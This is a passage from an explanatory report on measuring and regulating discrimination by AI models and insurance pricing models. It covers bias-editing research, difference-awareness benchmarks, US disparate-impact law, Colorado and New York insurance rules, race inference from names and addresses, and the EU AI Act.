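In four open-weight models, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test, and usually to less than one. It also worked on the résumés that mentioned colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using texts that did not rely on colleges. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points, depending on the model. An earlier attempt by other researchers removed only about half of the racial bias and did not generalize well to new prompts.

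Editing a model's internals is the most effective remedy in these studies, but it requires access that an employer renting a commercial model over the internet usually lacks. The edit also covers only the groups its developers thought to include. Karvonen and Marks tested it only for race (Black and white) and gender (male and female).

An edit can also change a model's behaviour without erasing the information about a person's group. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested methods for switching the gender that Llama 2, an older open-weight model, represents internally. Before any edit, a newly trained classifier could recover the original gender from the model's internal numbers 78% of the time. That figure was 89% to 99% after edits by existing methods and 63% after edits by the paper's own method. These edits aimed to replace one gender with the other, so they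 do not directly test moving everyone to a midpoint.

### What "ignoring" means and how to test it

Ignoring a group can mean that the model receives no information about the group, that it doesn't use such information internally, or that the group has no effect on the output. A model can meet the last standard without meeting the others.

Anyone can check whether an application contains a name or a stated race, but it is much harder to check that it contains no information about race. Researchers can train a classifier to guess an applicant's race from the application. If the classifier succeeds, the application contains that information, but if it fails, a better classifier might still succeed.

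Tests of whether a model uses race internally give different results for different models. Tripathy and Buckmann examined the internal numbers of Gemma 3, which had approved mortgages for Black and white applicants at almost the same rate. The difference between the numbers for Black and white names grew through most of the layers and nearly vanished in the last one. When the researchers shifted the numbers for approved white applicants in the "Black" direction at certain middle layers, nearly all the approvals became rejections. Shifting the numbers for rejected Black applicants in the "white" direction turned far fewer rejections into approvals. In Qwen2.5, the method worked best on applications with Black names, and in Llama 3.1 it did not reliably change decisions.

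The strongest pushes were 40 times the ordinary difference between the groups, so this experiment shows that Gemma's decisions can respond to race, but not that they normally do. That possibility still matters for safety because the researchers found that new instructions or a little extra training could make the same model discriminate, so a lender that changes either should test the model again. A standard tool for finding interpretable features inside a model failed to find any for race, so failing to find them with such a tool does not show that race plays no part in the model's decisions.

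The effect on outputs is the easiest to test because it requires only enough pairs of applications to detect a gap of a given size. The result applies to the cues, prompts and model tested. Even when average outcomes are equal, the two applications in a pair can receive different decisions. In the mortgage test, this happened in 22 of the 1,500 pairs, with 12 decisions in favour of the white name and 10 in favour of the Black one. A bank could still owe those 22 applicants an explanation even if it accepted the overall gap of two approvals.

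Changing a name also leaves every other clue in place. If a model infers from an applicant's hobbies that she is a woman and lowers her score for it, giving her a man's name may not change the score. A tester would have to change the hobbies too, and then decide whether they are relevant to the job. The test is impossible with X-rays, because nobody can change a patient's race in the image and keep everything else the same.

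### When ignoring the group is the mistake

A model that always treats groups alike would pass every test based on changing names, but it would get some questions wrong. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, report that Claude wrongly described the US military's fitness requirements as the same for men and women. They tested ten models on 16,000 questions for "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently when there is a good reason to.

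Half of the questions called for different treatment and half for equal treatment. Some were about facts or law. For example, a synagogue in the United States may limit its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, although most employers may not consider religion. Others depended on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. Anyone who disagrees with those values can reasonably reject the scores on those questions.

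GPT-4o and Gemma 2 scored at least 95% on older fairness tests, most of which reward equal treatment, but rarely above 75% on the new ones. More capable models were better at avoiding different treatment when it was wrong, but no better at recognising when it was right. Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising when different treatment was right. For example, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation might then answer that neither sex was.

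The questions did not cover medicine, where this error could do the most harm. The kidney equation, for example, uses the patient's sex. Instructions to ignore protected features are therefore safer in a system with one narrow task, such as screening job applicants, than in a general assistant that also answers medical and legal questions.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* that models can often recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to decide whether the group should matter before answering. On the questions about values, this gave the best difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. But some models used the same shortcut when deciding whether the group should matter, and correcting that decision did not always improve the final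 answer. An employer or hospital that knows what its system is for can settle that question itself by specifying which features may affect which decisions.

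## Rules on inputs, tests on outputs and how they are enforced

An insurer can decide which features its pricing model may use, but its customers can't see which ones it actually uses. A law against using a protected feature therefore needs requirements that a regulator, court or outside auditor can check. Legislators can ban an input, restrict its proxies, require tests of results across groups, or make a firm justify a practice and look for a less harmful one.

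| Rule | What someone can check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on an input | The model's inputs, or quotes for invented customers who differ only in that input | Direct use of the feature | Proxies |
| Restrictions on proxies | Whether the model uses a listed factor | Known stand-ins, such as a driver's height | Combinations of permitted factors |
| Tests of results | Average prices, approval rates or errors by group | Gaps from any source | The cause of a gap, and proxy effects that cancel out |
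| Duty to justify | Evidence for the practice and its alternatives | Gaps with no good reason | Alternatives that nobody looked for |

A ban on an input is the easiest rule to enforce. The Irish study that requested quotes for otherwise identical men and women needed no access to any insurer's model. But an insurer that deletes sex and lets engine size take its place will pass that check. A regulator can add known proxies to the banned list, as Washington State briefly did with credit scores, but nobody can list every combination of inputs that might act as a proxy in a model with hundreds of them. Tests of results don't need such a list, though someone still has to work out what caused any gap between groups. Most current rules on AI therefore combine a test of results with a duty to justify them.

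### Disparate impact and the federal retreat

The US Supreme Court created the model for this combination in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that employees without them were already doing well. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the Court held them unlawful even though it did not find that the company meant to discriminate. A disparate-impact case now has three steps:

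1. The person complaining identifies a practice and shows that it causes a substantial gap between groups.
2. The firm shows that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The person complaining can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve that need.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The second rate is 70% of the first, below the 80% that American employment regulators have used as a rule of thumb since 1978. The lender replies that its model predicts defaults well. The applicants' expert then trains another model that approves 59% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, which raises the ratio to 85%. Defaults rise from 4.0% to 4.1% of loans. A court has to decide whether the second model meets the lender's needs well enough. If the law only banned race as an input and neither model used it, the court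 would not have to decide this.

Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing this doctrine. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing any law or regulation that imposes liability for disparate impact. He argued that the threat of lawsuits pushes firms to take race into account. That concern has some basis, since closing a gap in averages can require treating people differently by group. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, began removing disparate impact from its rules on equal credit. A month later the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

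The order did not repeal any statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it, so people can still sue under both laws. But a rejected applicant seldom knows how a firm treated other applicants, while a federal agency could demand the firm's records before deciding whether there was a case.

### State rules for insurers

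American states regulate most insurance, and several have taken the opposite approach. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021), usually called SB 21-169, bans unfair discrimination by race, colour, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or gender expression, but not by age. It also bars insurers from using external data or predictive models that unfairly discriminate on these grounds, under rules that the state's insurance commissioner must write. A disparity is unfair when it exceeds what the data's reasonable correlation with losses and costs can explain. Colorado therefore accepts some gaps in average prices that demographic parity would forbid.

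The commissioner's rules are narrower than the Act. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) requires insurers to set up policies and controls to find out whether their external data and models discriminate by race, but not by the other protected features. The regulation first applied to life insurers, and since October 2025 it has also covered car and health insurers. Actuarial Review reports that they had to comply fully by 1 July 2026, and that recorded driving data now count as external data. An insurer that replaces sex with driving data must therefore check those data for racial discrimination.

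Insurers in Colorado must correct any unfair discrimination "detected through quantitative testing requirements established by the Division". Willkie's *Colorado Division of Insurance Adopts Amended AI Governance Regulation* (2025) noted in September 2025 that the Division was still considering what those tests should be. Until the Division decides, Colorado can check that an insurer has committees and written procedures, but it has no official test for whether the insurer's prices need correcting.

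New York relies on guidance that its Department of Financial Services issued in July 2024. Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 explains how existing law applies when insurers use AI or external data for underwriting and pricing. Under the letter, an insurer should check for disproportionate effects on protected classes, look for a legitimate explanation for any it finds, and then search for a less discriminatory variable or method. A disparate-impact case follows the same steps, but here the insurer carries out all of them itself before anyone sues.

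The Department suggests several statistics, such as the ratio between two groups' approval rates. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* points out that the guidance does not settle whether to adjust them for risk factors first, a choice that can decide the result. In the smoking example, if the insurer deletes sex, women pay more than men by about 12% of the average price, but men and women with the same smoking status pay the same. The insurer could therefore report a 12% gap without adjusting for smoking, or no gap after adjusting for it.

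Most other states that have acted follow a model bulletin from the NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. The bulletin stresses testing for errors, bias and unfair discrimination but does not prescribe a test. Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, counted 23 states and Washington, D.C. that had adopted it by early 2026. Regulators in 12 states have been trying out a common tool for examining how insurers govern their AI systems. They could use it to find that an insurer has no record of testing its model, but that finding would not establish that the model discriminates.

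Connecticut adopted the bulletin in 2024 and added a yearly certification by insurers, according to Day Pitney's *Connecticut Insurance Department Adopts NAIC Model AI Bulletin* (2024). The state now proposes to require ongoing testing and a way to halt unauthorised actions by AI, as Rodriguez (2026) reported on 4 December in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*. Repeated testing makes sense for systems whose behaviour can change with a new prompt or a little extra training. California is at an earlier stage. Its insurance department will hold a public workshop on 15 December and has asked insurers to describe their use of AI by 30 December, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

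### Comparing a model with and without race

Colorado's Division of Insurance did publish a draft test for life insurers, on 27 September 2023, as Locke Lord's *Colorado Exposes Draft Life Insurance AI Data Testing Regulations for Unfair Discrimination* (2023) reported. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, and *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* describe how it would work:

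1. The insurer chooses the outcomes to test, such as whether it approved each applicant and the premium it charged per $1,000 of cover.
2. It infers each applicant's race from their name and address.
3. It fits a regression of each outcome on inferred race, holding constant the type of policy, the amount of cover, age, sex and tobacco use.
4. If a racial gap is statistically significant and exceeds five percentage points in approvals or 5% of the average premium, the insurer looks for the cause.
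5. To do so, it fits two more regressions. Both contain the traditional underwriting factors and the external data, but only one contains inferred race. If the coefficient on an external variable differs between them, that variable may be contributing to unfair discrimination.

The last step uses the idea behind Pope and Sydnor's method. In the smoking example, a regression of claims on smoking alone gives smoking a coefficient of 0.053. Adding sex to the regression lowers the coefficient to about 0.022. The difference of 0.031 is the part of the first coefficient that reflected the effect of sex, because most smokers were women.

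That comparison used claims, as the Federal Trade Commission did when it studied credit scores in 2007. Colorado's draft used approvals and premiums, which can hide a proxy completely. Suppose the insurer deletes sex and charges smokers 0.229 and non-smokers 0.176. Prices then depend only on smoking, so a regression of price on smoking gives a coefficient of 0.053 whether or not it also includes sex. If Colorado's procedure covered sex, it would miss this proxy even earlier, because step 3 holds tobacco use constant, which removes the 12% gap between women and men. If the same figures described a shopping habit, which the draft does not hold constant, the insurer would find the gap at step 4 but no variable responsible for it at step 5, although more than half of the surcharge would come from guessing sex.

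In practice the coefficients would usually shift a little, because an insurer's formula is more complicated than the regression that imitates it. A shift may therefore reflect a poor imitation rather than a proxy. A regulator could avoid this problem by running the last step on claims as well, though a life insurer may need decades to collect enough claims.

Insurers complained instead that the draft gave them too little freedom in designing the test. In June 2024 the American Council of Life Insurers proposed a version that would test only for racial gaps that the model's output does not explain. This version could detect an underwriter overriding the model to the disadvantage of Black applicants, but it would miss discrimination inside the model, because controlling for a biased score hides that bias.

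Colorado does not appear to have adopted either version. The Division was still considering its testing standards in September 2025, and the papers from March and May 2026 still describe the 2023 proposal as a draft.

### Guessing race from a name and an address

Few insurers know their customers' race, so the draft relied on a method known as Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding. Its simpler version uses only a surname and an address. Let r be a racial group, s a surname and g a neighbourhood. The probability that someone belongs to group r is

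P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) P(g | r′), summed over all groups r′.

P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, which the census publishes for common names. P(g | r) is the share of the whole group that lives in the neighbourhood. Suppose 40% of people with a surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood contains 0.3% of the state's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is

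(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 67%.

The fuller version also multiplies by the share of each racial group that has the person's first name. Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated within a racial group. That assumption fails when, for example, relatives with the same surname live near one another.

American lending regulators made this kind of inference famous. In 2013 they inferred the race of Ally Bank's car-loan borrowers and ordered the bank to pay $80 million to car buyers for discriminatory loan pricing. Republican staff on a House committee attacked the method as "junk science" in 2015.

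Xin and colleagues measured the method's errors on 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where people state their race when they register. The researchers assigned each voter to the most probable group. Of 433,825 Black voters, the method classed 65% as Black and 32% (140,072) as white. About 22% of the people it classed as Black were white.

Mixing groups in this way should make a gap look smaller. The researchers gave each voter the average car insurance premium for their zip code, age and sex, and found that Black voters paid $2.66 a month more than white voters. With the errors above, the people classed as Black should pay about $2.08 more than white voters on average, and the people classed as white, who include many Black voters, about $0.37 more. The measured gap would shrink to $1.71. Instead it grew:

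| Premium gap between Black and white voters, per month | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Race as voters reported it | $2.66 | $1.74 |
| Inferred race | $3.42 | $2.27 |

The estimated gap grew because errors in inferring race depend on where people live. The method tends to class Black voters in mostly white suburbs as white, and white voters in mostly Black areas as Black. Premiums in these data are higher in areas with larger Black populations, so the people it classes as Black include too many from areas with high premiums. An auditor who used inferred race would have overstated the gap by about 30%.

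The size of this error may be specific to the study. It used average premiums for a standard driver in 100 zip codes, so race could affect the price only through place, age and sex. Other studies have found that inferred race can also understate gaps. An auditor who doesn't know the direction of the error can't correct for it by tightening or loosening the threshold. Xin and colleagues advise using such tests to decide where to look, not as a definitive measure of discrimination.

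### An audit of Illinois car insurers

Even an auditor who knows everyone's race can get the statistics wrong. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* tested 34 car insurers in Illinois using quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The quotes were all for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents, across 923 zip codes. They were on average 35.5% higher in zip codes where most residents were not white, although claims costs there were only 11.6% higher.

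The researchers first checked whether the effect of local claims costs on price shifted when they added the zip code's racial make-up. The usual formula assumes that the regressions with and without racial make-up are independent, and it found none of the 34 shifts significant. But both regressions use the same prices, so their errors largely cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Correcting for this made the margin of error 92% smaller on average, and all 34 shifts became significant. The researchers flagged the 16 insurers whose coefficient changed by more than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves.

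Those flags are weak evidence of proxy discrimination. The only rating variable in the public data was local claims cost, a state average for 2012 to 2014 that insurers may not have used. The test also compares prices, so it has the same weakness as Colorado's last step. A shift may mean that the insurers use another factor that the regression omits.

The paper's more useful proposal is to make the insurer show that any price gap is smaller than a tolerance set in advance, here 5% of the average premium, or $18.51 a year. If the plausible range for the gap is $5 to $12, the insurer passes. If the range is $25 to $40, it fails, and if it is $10 to $30, the auditor needs more data. Under an ordinary significance test, a small audit may clear an insurer just because it has too few quotes to detect a gap, while a huge one will fail an insurer for a gap of a few cents.

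All 34 insurers failed, with gaps of at least $34 a year between minority and white zip codes after adjusting for claims costs and for being in Chicago. An insurance industry group had objected to ProPublica's original analysis because state averages may not match each insurer's own costs, and that objection still applies. A regulator could answer it by running the same test on the insurers' own claims records, which the researchers did not have.

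### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates how AI systems are built and used more than the results they produce. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance, but not those that do so in car and home insurance. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Banks and insurers that use these systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights.

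These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, so lenders and insurers have 16 more months to prepare. Existing discrimination law applies in the meantime, including the ban on pricing by sex that followed *Test-Achats*.

The Act does not set a maximum gap between groups or choose a group fairness criterion, so a regulator can more easily penalise an insurer that never looked for bias than one that looked, found a gap and decided it was justified. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of important decisions that rely on high-risk systems. That right will help less if the explanation comes from a language model, because these explanations often leave out the feature that changed the model's decision.

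### Collecting data in order to test for discrimination

European data protection law generally forbids firms from processing information about race, religion, health or sexual orientation, with limited exceptions. The AI Act adds an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. Developers must restrict access to the data, may not pass them on, and must delete them once they have corrected the bias. Sex and age are not in this specially protected category, so insurers can test for gaps between men and women under the ordinary rules.

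American law is less consistent. Federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race when someone applies for a car loan or credit card, but require mortgage lenders to collect and report it. An auditor can therefore check mortgages using the race applicants stated, but usually has to estimate race to check car loans. New York's regulator does not expect insurers to collect more data on protected characteristics just to run its tests, and lets them infer those characteristics by accepted statistical methods.

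People who want firms to collect demographic data argue that a firm can't find a proxy for something it has never recorded. A firm that doesn't collect the data also avoids creating evidence against itself. Opponents reply that records of religion or ethnicity can leak, and that firms could later use records held for testing in pricing or advertising.

Inferring race still raises a privacy problem, because it assigns people a race without asking them and gives them no chance to refuse or correct a mistake. If a firm may infer race for an audit, it is hard to see why it should never be allowed to ask, as long as answering is voluntary and the answers stay out of the pricing system.

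Xin and colleagues point to a compromise that the British government has explored, in which a trusted third party holds the protected data. Customers would tell this body their ethnicity, and the insurer would send it each customer's price and permitted features. The body would link the records, run the tests and return only the results, so the insurer would never learn any customer's ethnicity. The body could also use the same ethnicity data to test several insurers.

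This arrangement still creates a sensitive database that someone has to pay for and keep secure. The body would also have to withhold results for very small groups, because an insurer that saw the average price for two people could work out who they were.
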